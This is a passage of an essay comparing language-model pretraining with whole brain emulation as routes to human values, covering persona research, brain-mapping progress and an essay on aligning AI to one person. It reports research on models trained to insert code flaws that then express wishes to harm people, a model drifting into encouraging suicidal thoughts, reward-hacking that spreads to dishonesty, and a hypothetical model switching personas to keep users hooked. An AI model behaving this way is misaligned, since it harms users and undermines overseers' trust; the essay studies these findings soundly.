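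Park's revised results look much better. Simulations given a person's interview and survey answers agreed with that person on 73% of questions and with a generic simulation on 64%, whereas the twins agreed more with the generic simulation than with the person. For questions with ordered answers, the estimated correlation with the participants was 0.64, but the method allows for coarse answer options and so tends to give higher figures than a plain correlation.

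The kind of question probably explains more of the difference than the newer model does, though the model may account for some of it. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation was 0.232. The General Social Survey covers religion, family, politics and work, as did the interviews. Even after removing overlapping questions, Park's team estimates that people stated the answer to one question in ten during their interviews and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten more. Peng's studies put people in situations that their earlier answers hardly covered.

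This evidence suggests that a model can extend a person's known attitudes to related ones but does much worse with unfamiliar decisions. From an interview with the daughter's grandmother, it might infer what she thinks of divorce. Whether she would lend the girl money for the train is more like one of Peng's questions. In both studies, most of the model's information about the individual came from the individual. Pretraining supplied general knowledge of how people's attitudes are related, which is valuable but is not the same as storing thousands of complete people.

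### The Assistant as a selected character

Most users talk to the default Assistant and never ask the model to answer as a Jordanian or a grandmother. Marks and colleagues regard the Assistant as one of many personas learned in pretraining, which post-training then selects. They call this account the persona selection model. Under it, a good way to predict the effect of training on a reply is to ask what sort of character would give that reply.

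Their best evidence is a set of surprising results showing that training a model to do one thing can change how it behaves elsewhere. When researchers trained models to slip security flaws into computer code, the models also began to say they wanted to harm people. The link seems to be the character of the coder rather than the code, since someone who sabotages a colleague's program is more likely than others to be malicious. The effect goes away if the training prompts explicitly ask for flawed code, because writing it is then just following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between playing a bully in a school play, which teaches a child to act, and being praised for real bullying, which teaches a child to bully.

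Assistants also make mistakes that only a human character would make. One Claude model, while running a vending machine business, promised to deliver goods in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. A company would have no obvious reason to train a program to do that.

Studies of models' internal states also suggest that post-training uses what pretraining has already put there. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions corresponding to character traits appear in a model's internal state early in pretraining, and that adding those early directions to the finished assistant still changed how strongly it showed the traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can read emotional content from the internal states of base models as accurately as from those of trained assistants.

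Post-training still matters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested an idea close to that of Aydin and colleagues, with a desired persona in the training text from the beginning. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of whether it followed a set of principles, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be chance. Most of the advantage appeared only after post-training tied the Assistant to that persona, so a model can have a character available without answering as that character.

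Marks and colleagues aren't sure that the character fully explains the model's behavior, since the network might also have aims that belong to no character. They also aren't sure their account will stay true as companies do more post-training, which gives a network more opportunity to learn things it didn't get from text.

### Which people the Assistant resembles

If post-training selects a character, researchers can try to identify it by comparing it with others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a pirate, a hermit and a swarm, and recorded the average internal state for each. They then looked for the main ways in which the roles differed and where the models' normal behaviour fell among them.

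The largest difference between roles, in all three models, ran from theatrical and fantastic roles to sober professional ones. The Assistant was within 3% of the professional extreme, but towards the middle on the next nine dimensions. The roles most like it included the generalist, interpreter and synthesizer. In two of the models, the roles least like it included the fool, zealot and narcissist. The same axis already existed in base models, where it favoured helpful human types such as consultants and coaches and suppressed spiritual ones.

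These similarities are as much in manner as in values. A consultant can be devout, and two consultants could give the daughter opposite advice. Still, a character whose main distinguishing feature sets it apart from prophets and pilgrims may more readily argue for a career than for a religious duty. This is a guess. Researchers could test it by having base models answer the WVS in the voice of a consultant and comparing the results with the Assistant's.

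Lu and colleagues think that the Assistant comes from "an amalgamation of many character archetypes and tropes", which sounds more like blending than selecting. They also find that post-training ties models to it only loosely. Conversations about the model's own nature, or with emotionally vulnerable users, tended to pull models away from the Assistant. In one test with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers kept the model's internal state within its normal range along the axis, it stopped doing so. If a daughter in tears about her father causes this kind of drift, a different character might answer her than would answer someone who asked calmly about the same dilemma.

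Some of the Assistant's values don't come from a population. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors as its authors. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), a Bloomberg article, reports that the company uses the constitution to produce artificial training text and to rank replies. Anthropic cautions that Claude's output may not always live up to it.

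No surveyed population wrote the constitution, and parts of the character it helps to create have few precedents in human writing. Marks and colleagues mention, as examples, comfort with being switched off or altered and cooperation with many copies of oneself. They describe the constitution as an attempt to supply a new archetype, which post-training can then draw out.

### A selected person or a new blend

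Probably no single writer shares the Assistant's values, so the Assistant is not literally one member selected from a mixture. It combines a consultant's manner, a company's principles and the tastes of the people who rated its replies, and it describes itself as an AI. It is more like a character in a novel, whom the novelist assembled from acquaintances and earlier books. Such a character can be consistent throughout the novel even though it matches nobody the novelist knew.

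Under Premise 3, a composite must be either incoherent or held by nobody. A well-made character is coherent, so the remaining question is whether a character can hold values. If it can, the values belong to someone new. That isn't much of an objection by itself, since every child who grows up between two traditions ends up with a combination that neither parent had. The objection would have to be that the new combination lies outside the human range or lacks human structure, and measurement could test both claims.

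Prompting the base model with descriptions of human writers could also distinguish selection from blending. If post-training only selects, some description should get the model to reproduce the Assistant's whole profile of values. If no description comes close, but descriptions of different people reproduce different parts of the profile, the Assistant is a blend. Marks and colleagues doubt the strictest version of selection, in which post-training only reweights existing hypotheses about who is writing. Studies comparing models before and after post-training found that a small fraction of internal features were new, under 1% in one case, and that these often related to behaviors such as refusing a request.

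### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that any of this makes the model itself humanlike. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they ask the reader to imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a certain bar as an individual, well enough to play any of them on request. She doesn't get drunk herself, and if she did, her work would suffer because she would start to confuse one customer with another.

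They conclude more generally that learning to predict many different people is not the same as being one person. People can predict a friend's anger partly by feeling a little of it themselves, because both have the same kind of brain. A network starts out with nothing in common with the people it predicts, so it can't do this and will probably find another way. In their view, even an AI that learned to produce only kind words would still be playing a role.

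Part of this argument supports the hope against premise 2. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that training doesn't reward imitating an average drunk, which is also the mixture theory's point. But the rest is a further objection to the hope, beyond premise 2. A model could keep every culture perfectly separate and still share none of their values, just as the actress can play each drunk without sharing the drunks' values.

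The comparison is convincing as an account of the predictor. A network that permanently held the father's values would mispredict the daughter, so training would push it away from holding anyone's values. The results from the country prompts also fit this account. Three of the four models matched the survey more closely when asked to predict how someone from a country would answer than when asked to answer as that person, so they were better at describing a culture than at playing a member of it.

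The comparison shows less about the character. Drunkenness suits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument because it would make a predictor less accurate, whereas caring about one's family wouldn't. A network could represent the father's priorities, let them govern what it writes while it is writing as him, and drop them afterwards without losing accuracy. According to the website, even a detailed simulation doesn't usually take over the predictor. But if the simulated priorities determine the advice a user gets, or the actions a program takes on her behalf, they are doing what a value system does. Most of the website's argument about anger and drunkenness is about whether anybody feels anything, which is a separate question.

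The actress also has a life of her own. She wants to be paid, she gets tired, and she can walk out of the theatre. We know this because she is human, and it is why her insincerity on stage matters. Nobody has shown that a base model has private aims like hers. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. At the other, it resembles an operating system, which runs the character and has no aims of its own. In between, it might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to run, and that mechanism might serve an aim that none of the characters has.

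In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that announced a coin flip between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. The message stopped just before the result. Claude wrote the result that led to the task it likes 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, while the base model behind it wrote the two about equally often. The Assistant's preferences affected the continuation even though the user was the one speaking. This could happen if the model were like an actress with her own agenda, or if it were a program in which the Assistant's traits had leaked into everything it writes, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

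### What long reinforcement learning would reveal

The two pictures should diverge as companies use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, such as a working program, instead of for predicting text. Networks that started from random settings have learned superhuman chess this way, without any human games to copy. Whatever pursues the win in such a network isn't a persona, because the network had no text to learn one from. Enough of this training could also give a language model aims that didn't come from text.

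If a character governs a model's behaviour, rewarding the model for cheating on programming tests should also make it somewhat more dishonest in other matters, and telling it during training that cheating is allowed should prevent the wider dishonesty. If very long training instead made the model an expert cheat without changing its character, whether or not it had been told that cheating was allowed, the persona account would explain less of what the model does. This wouldn't yet prove that the network has aims of its own, since people also have isolated habits.

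A stronger test would look for an aim that persists when the model changes roles. Researchers could have the trained model write as many different characters, including some who would oppose the aim, and check whether the results still tend to serve it. Leakage remains a good explanation if the aim matches the Assistant's known preferences, as in the coin experiment, but is much less plausible if the aim matches what the training rewarded and no character would want it. Marks and colleagues imagine a model rewarded for keeping users talking, which learns to switch personas until it finds one the user can't leave. Each persona might be sincerely kind to the daughter without trying to keep her up all night.

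Researchers could also repeat the experiment with early persona directions at intervals during a long training run. If directions from pretraining gradually stopped affecting the model's behavior while it still pursued goals competently, something else would be guiding that behavior. Marks and colleagues didn't notice their account becoming less reliable during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer this as an impression, not a measurement.

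## What emulating a single mind would keep and lose

Premise 4 is that an emulation of one person would have coherent values that someone actually holds. The coherence is doubtful. People who had to choose repeatedly between two kidney patients sometimes changed their answer, and a faithful copy of one of them would do the same. Removing that inconsistency would make the copy more coherent, but it would no longer judge as that person does.

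Whether somebody holds the values, the other half of the premise, depends on how much of a person the emulation reproduces and how long it stays like its original.

### Why past answers are not enough

Suppose a program has a record of all the advice the grandmother ever gave. All of it fits both the rule "obey your father" and the rule "keep the family together", because the fathers she knew all wanted their children near them. If a father then orders his son out of the house for good, the two rules lead to opposite advice, and nobody could tell from the record which rule was hers.

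Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. They describe a system by its state x, its inputs I and its outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Here f determines how one state leads to the next, and g determines what behaviour an observer sees. A simulation only has to match O, while an emulation must have the same f as the original, apart from a relabelling of the states. Because brains are noisy, the copy should behave as the original might have behaved with the same noise, but it doesn't have to match the original moment by moment.

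*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on someone's diary as a simulation in this sense. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions but will probably fail in situations unlike those in the diary. If someone asks about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

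Values depend on emotion and the ability to learn as well as on memory. The grandmother may put duty first when she is calm and the girl's safety first when she is frightened, so a copy without fear would give only the advice she gives when calm. She may also soften after a neighbour's daughter comes home happy from the city, or after a good argument. A copy that couldn't learn or reflect would keep the opinions she had on the day of the scan. It would also be useless for proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, which depend on what people would want after more thought.

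### How much detail a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom's report followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It lists eleven levels of detail at which a program could model a brain, from abstract modules down to quantum physics. These are the middle ones:

| Level | What the program keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 3 | The average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | When neurons fire, and the changing state of the synapses (the contacts between neurons) |
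| 5 | Also the ion channels, currents and voltages in each cell, and the effects of modulating chemicals |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in parts of the cell |
| 7 | Also the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |

In an informal poll, most participants thought emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. John Fiala, who proposed the scale, thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, and that level 6 or below was probably necessary for everything the brain computes.

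All these estimates assume scale separation, which means that events below some level affect the levels above only in ways that a simpler description can capture. A computer's logic operations are separate from its electric currents in this sense, so one computer can emulate another without modelling its currents. Turbulent fluids lack this separation. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that if brains lack it too, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

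Neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, make values particularly hard to copy. Researchers knew of more than 200 in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation probably needs all their interactions because they affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness. A scan that captured the grandmother's wiring but not this chemistry might preserve her knowledge of her family but lose her feelings about them.

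Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people could copy a whole brain without understanding how it works, as long as they knew its parts and the rules by which those parts affect one another. If they are right, an emulation could carry someone's values without anyone having identified them, which is also the hope for pretraining.

Even the rules for the parts are hard to work out. Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, told the AI safety institute MIRI in an interview (*Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, 2014) that the report isn't really a roadmap. He argues that it deals almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and hardly at all with system identification, which means inferring from measurements what an unknown system does. Finding the grandmother's two rules is a small example of this.

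### What researchers have copied so far

Nobody has come close to copying a human brain. The figures below, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues, describe the field in 2025.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (302 neurons) | About ten complete maps | About half of the neurons at once |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male's brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
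| Larval zebrafish | Whole brains imaged, with checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1% of the brain |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small areas, in patients |

Cost is one obstacle. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost about $8.6 trillion even at the lower price, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

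A wiring map is also far from a working brain. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains what was measured and what was assumed in the best-known model of a whole fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The modellers took which neurons connect, and at how many points, from a map of the female brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A separate program predicted from images whether each synapse excites or inhibits. The modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and timing because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

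The model still made testable predictions. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as a real fly does when it touches something sweet. They then used light to activate the predicted neurons in living flies, and found that some predictions were right and others were wrong. The result shows that wiring alone determines some behaviour.

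The map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Cell* in September 2026, covers more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synapses. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* explains that this map too is a basis for models rather than a digital copy. Enthusiasts soon connected it to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault examines how these demonstrations work and concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. One network that seemed to play a rhythm game had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

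Mineault also points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that how they work depends largely on their wiring, while a mammal's cortex depends much more on learning. Success with flies may therefore be weak evidence that emulation can copy the parts of a person that come from upbringing, which presumably include many of her values.

### A company's claim to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, an American start-up, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company's researchers connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body, and the two exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. A few neurons in the brain model determine what the fly does next, and separate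 controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video, by making the fly groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington that supports a similar point. After training, a network based on a worm's wiring could control a virtual fly's body. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence about which animal's brain is controlling the body.

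Eon Systems acknowledges that its model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A hungry fly responds to sugar differently from one that has just eaten, and this is about the closest a fly comes to having priorities. The virtual fly is also a composite that matches no fly that ever lived. Its wiring comes from one female, its body from an X-ray scan of a fly, and its gait from controllers trained on the walking of real flies.

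The company intends to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years and eventually a human brain, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The largest mouse-mapping projects under way in 2025 were aiming for 2–3% of the brain. Stanford researchers have a different plan, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). They want to train a model of the human brain on data that they will collect over five years, though there are doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. A model that learns to match recordings might do so without having the same internal causes as the brain, so it could turn out to be a simulation.

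Nobody knows yet how accurate a copy of a brain must be to behave like the original. In the comments under *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argues that brains may tolerate imperfect copying because artificial networks still work after developers remove connections or round off numbers. Another replies that rounding errors are mostly independent, while leaving out a signalling pathway causes the same error throughout the brain. When chess players voted, their scattered blunders cancelled out, but a misconception they shared did not. Similarly, if the missing pathway affects attachment or fear, adding neurons won't correct the error.

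### Loss by omission and loss by pooling

Text and brain scans both lose information about people's values, but in different ways. Information can be lost by omission, when nobody wrote it down or recorded it, or by pooling, when the record no longer shows which judgments came from the same person.

People leave a great deal out of what they write. The daughter's father may write about duty and never mention that he is afraid of living alone. People also do things they wouldn't describe, and some write nothing. More text can fill some of these gaps. A model trained on franker letters from other fathers can learn that talk of duty sometimes hides fear, but those letters don't show whether this father is afraid.

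More text doesn't help with pooling in the same way. In the earlier example of three equal populations, two thirds of people think a daughter owes her father obedience and two thirds think she should choose her own work. Suppose everyone posts the first opinion on one website and the second on another, under a different name. Someone who collects both sites learns the two shares but can only tell that between one third and two thirds of people hold both opinions. The true figure is one third, but a billion more posts of this kind would not narrow that range.

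If 1,000 people chosen at random reveal which two posts are theirs, the collector can estimate the share of the population who hold both opinions to within about three percentage points. The collector couldn't do this with even a billion anonymous posts. But to learn what the father thinks, the collector would need to know which posts are his.

Real training text is somewhere between these extremes. A memoir or a long forum thread contains many of one person's judgments, and models have evidently learned from such documents which attitudes tend to go together. But ten yes-or-no judgments can combine in 1,024 ways, and a document that includes two of them provides little evidence about the other eight.

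| | Text by many people | A scan of one brain |
|---|---|---|
| What it omits | Unwritten motives, unrecorded conduct, people who don't write | Whatever the scan can't resolve, such as the exact strength of a synapse |
| What would reduce the omission | More varied text, but only partly | Finer scans, and recordings of the living brain |
| What it pools | Judgments whose authors are unknown | Nothing, as long as all the data come from that brain |
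| What would reduce the pooling | Information about who wrote what | Measuring more in that brain and borrowing less from others |

The qualification about a scan's data matters in practice because Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult. They therefore recommend learning how structure predicts function in small animals and using that to estimate what researchers can't measure in larger brains. An emulation of the grandmother built this way would have her wiring, but many of its settings would come from other brains. If those settings govern how strongly she reacts to a frightened child, the copy would have her memories but someone else's temperament, or an average one. The emulation would then involve pooling as well as omission, and premise 4 would fail for the reason the critics give against pretraining.

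### What "lossy" can mean exactly

Calling pretraining a lossy route to human values doesn't specify what it loses or how to measure the loss. In information theory, a compression has a rate, the number of bits it keeps, and a distortion, the size of the resulting errors. Somebody has to choose how to measure those errors. JPEG compression discards slight changes of colour because people hardly notice them, so the distortion is small for a viewer but might be large for a scientist studying those colours.

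Henry Conklin, in his post on the Princeton AI Blog, applies a version of this idea called the information bottleneck. The compressor should keep what helps to predict some target and discard the rest. In symbols, it tries to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where X is the original, T the compressed version and Y the target. I(X;T) is the number of bits that T contains about X, and β sets how much each bit about the target is worth. In pretraining, X is the text so far and Y is the text that comes next. Anything in X that doesn't help to predict Y counts as irrelevant, so losing it adds nothing to the distortion.

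Two men might defend their religion in the same words, though one believes out of love and the other out of fear of his neighbours. If this difference never affects what they write, an ideal compression of their text treats them alike and loses no information about the text. But only the man who believes out of love would keep the fasts after moving to a city where nobody knew him. A compression can therefore preserve text perfectly and still miss differences in values. It can also lose a lot of text without losing any values, for example by dropping the exact wording of a million recipes.

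Conklin counts two losses before training even starts. People write only some of what they know and think on the internet, and the training collection contains only some of the internet. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, limits what any later step can do. If V is a person's values and a model learns about them only through the text X, then

I(V;T) ≤ I(V;X)

So however large the model is and however long it trains, it can't contain more information about the person's values than the text does. The same inequality applies to a scan. But if a person's values depend only on her brain, all the information lost is lost in scanning and modelling, whereas with text, much of it is already lost by the time she finishes writing.

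Post-training teaches a model to give replies that people prefer, rather than to predict the next piece of text. According to Conklin, information that helped only with predicting text then tends to disappear. Suppose a base model distinguishes how a devout father would refuse his daughter from how a secular one would. If raters like the same tactful reply in both cases, the distinction no longer helps the model produce replies they prefer. Whether post-training removes the distinction or leaves it in the model unused is an empirical question.

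### The case for aligning an AI to one person

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) treats emulation as the main hope for an AI that shares anyone's aims. It defines two claims, each with a weak and a strong form:

| | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Near-perfect agreement between an emulation and its original is possible |
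| Upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent that shares a typical person's aims unless it is built around an emulation of her | A perfectly aligned successor must be an emulation |

The author accepts both sufficiency claims, though the strong one only for some people, and finds strong necessity "reasonably plausible". The argument for necessity is that a program needs an ever more detailed model of a person to predict what she would want across many different tasks, and that this model eventually becomes an emulation. In the comments, the author adds that a person's values may be about as complex as her mind, in which case the only way to work them out exactly is to run the mind.

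Parents and friends seem to be counterexamples, since they care about people they are not copies of. The author replies that parents partly shape their children to share their values, and that close friends have detailed models of each other. The daughter's father fits this reply, because he loves her and still wants something different for her. But he also cares about her at least a little, and weak sufficiency is only the claim that an emulation would do the same. Necessity is about much closer agreement, so confidence in weak sufficiency is no reason to think that a copy would agree that closely.

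Some values refer to the person who has them, and these can put a copy in conflict with its original. If the daughter wants to take the job herself, her emulation will want it too, but there is only one job. The author calls such values indexical and thinks one might be able to "re-center" them on the copy, though this could fail for people whose values are highly indexical.

The essay rejects "human values" as a target and aims only to align one program with one person. It treats this as easier and better defined than alignment with an abstract good. The objection is fair against the view that human values exist apart from people. It is weaker against the claim that people share values, because the nearly universal approval of cooperation in anthropologists' records is a fact about many actual people.

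Because nobody can scan a brain well enough to emulate it, the author would train a program to predict one person's actions with help from her brain data. The data are meant to make prediction so easy that the program has little need to become a clever predictor with a mind separate from hers. At first, the program could read off a decision that her brain had already made. Training would therefore use data recorded earlier and earlier before each action, so that the program had to learn how her thoughts lead to her choices.

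The program must also receive everything that affects her from outside. If she reads a letter that isn't in its input, it has to predict the contents, and it starts learning to predict the world instead of her. The author considers this the biggest obstacle and doesn't know how hard it would be to overcome in practice.

This proposal reduces both kinds of loss. Brain data reveal some of what she never writes or does, and a program trained from scratch on her alone doesn't mix her judgments with other people's. But the program learns only from situations she has been in. The author admits that extending the imitation to new situations is the main unsolved problem, and expects pure imitation to need more computing power than ordinary AI to reach the same ability.

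### Dangerous people, drift and power

One reader of the essay objected in the comments that some people's values are dangerous to everyone else, citing an executive with no apparent concern for others and religious ancestors who left a place where they could worship freely to build communities where nobody could disagree. A perfect copy of such a person would be perfectly aligned with that person's values and still be dangerous. The author answered that the plan is to emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everybody, so the others could band together and enforce rules as people do now. That may work, but only if no copy gets far ahead of the rest.

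Another reader expected copies' values to drift, because the reader's own had changed in ten years and a faster copy would change sooner. Even according to the essay, a copy would have to keep studying its original to keep understanding her goals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's profile of values correlates at 0.8 with her profile ten years earlier, and that the correlation is multiplied by 0.8 again with each further decade. A copy running 100 times as fast experiences 100 years in one calendar year. After that year, its correlation with the profile on the day of the scan is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, while hers is still about 0.98.

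Real adults may have a stable core that stops the correlation from falling so far. The author similarly says that people change less after they grow up and usually endorse the changes. The reader replied that this endorsement is mostly a tautology, because people judge their old values by their new ones. This disagreement hardly matters for premise 4, because even if the daughter's copy approves of everything it has become, it no longer has the values that somebody chose to copy, and may have a set of values that no living person holds.

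A copy could also have power that its original never had. One reader warned that large differences in power have always led to abuse, and imagined private servers full of emulations at their owner's mercy. Another worried that power would corrupt even carefully chosen candidates. The author considers governing such a society a serious challenge and hopes that early emulations would help to establish good rules. This is a particular problem for emulation because making the copy more accurate doesn't solve it. Nobody, including a kind neighbour herself, knows what she would do with a thousand servers, and a perfect copy of her would do the same.

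The author suggested choosing the first people to emulate partly for their ability in philosophy, so that an early mistake about values doesn't become permanent. A reader objected that people with this ability tend to be atheists, so the group would not represent humanity. In a reply mainly about other risks, the author mentioned wanting to upload "a lot of rationalists" in the second batch, which would make the group even less representative. A selection committee would give too much weight to people who reason as it does, just as pretraining gives too much weight to people who write a lot.

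### One person, a population or what people share

Emulating one person would reproduce an actual human value system, but not humanity's. A composite draws on many people's values but may not match any one person's. Which limitation is worse depends on whose values the machine is supposed to have.

An emulation is better in principle than a language model at reproducing one person's judgment. Someone might want an adviser that judges as her grandmother did, and other people's opinions would then be a source of error. A language model given a long interview with the grandmother can approximate her attitudes, but it fills the gaps with what people like her tend to think. An emulation would not need to guess if the scan was good enough and the copy had little time to drift from the original.

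A single emulation, however accurate, represents a population poorly because it leaves out everyone else's views. Emulating a random sample of people would fix that, but the emulations would still disagree. If three of them ranked the daughter's options as her grandmother, aunt and brother do, majority voting would again produce a cycle. Emulation preserves each person's values, so the problem of combining them remains. A text-trained model is already trained on evidence about far more people than anyone could scan, though it weights them by how much they wrote.

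A third target is the set of values people share. Emulating one person can't identify these values, because nothing in a single brain shows which of its values other people hold. Pooling many people's writing does little harm here, since a judgment that everyone makes stays the same whoever the writer is. The greater risk is that shared values are missing from the text, because people seldom write down what nobody disputes, although laws, scriptures and children's stories record much of it. Even a model that had learned all these shared duties couldn't rank them for the daughter.
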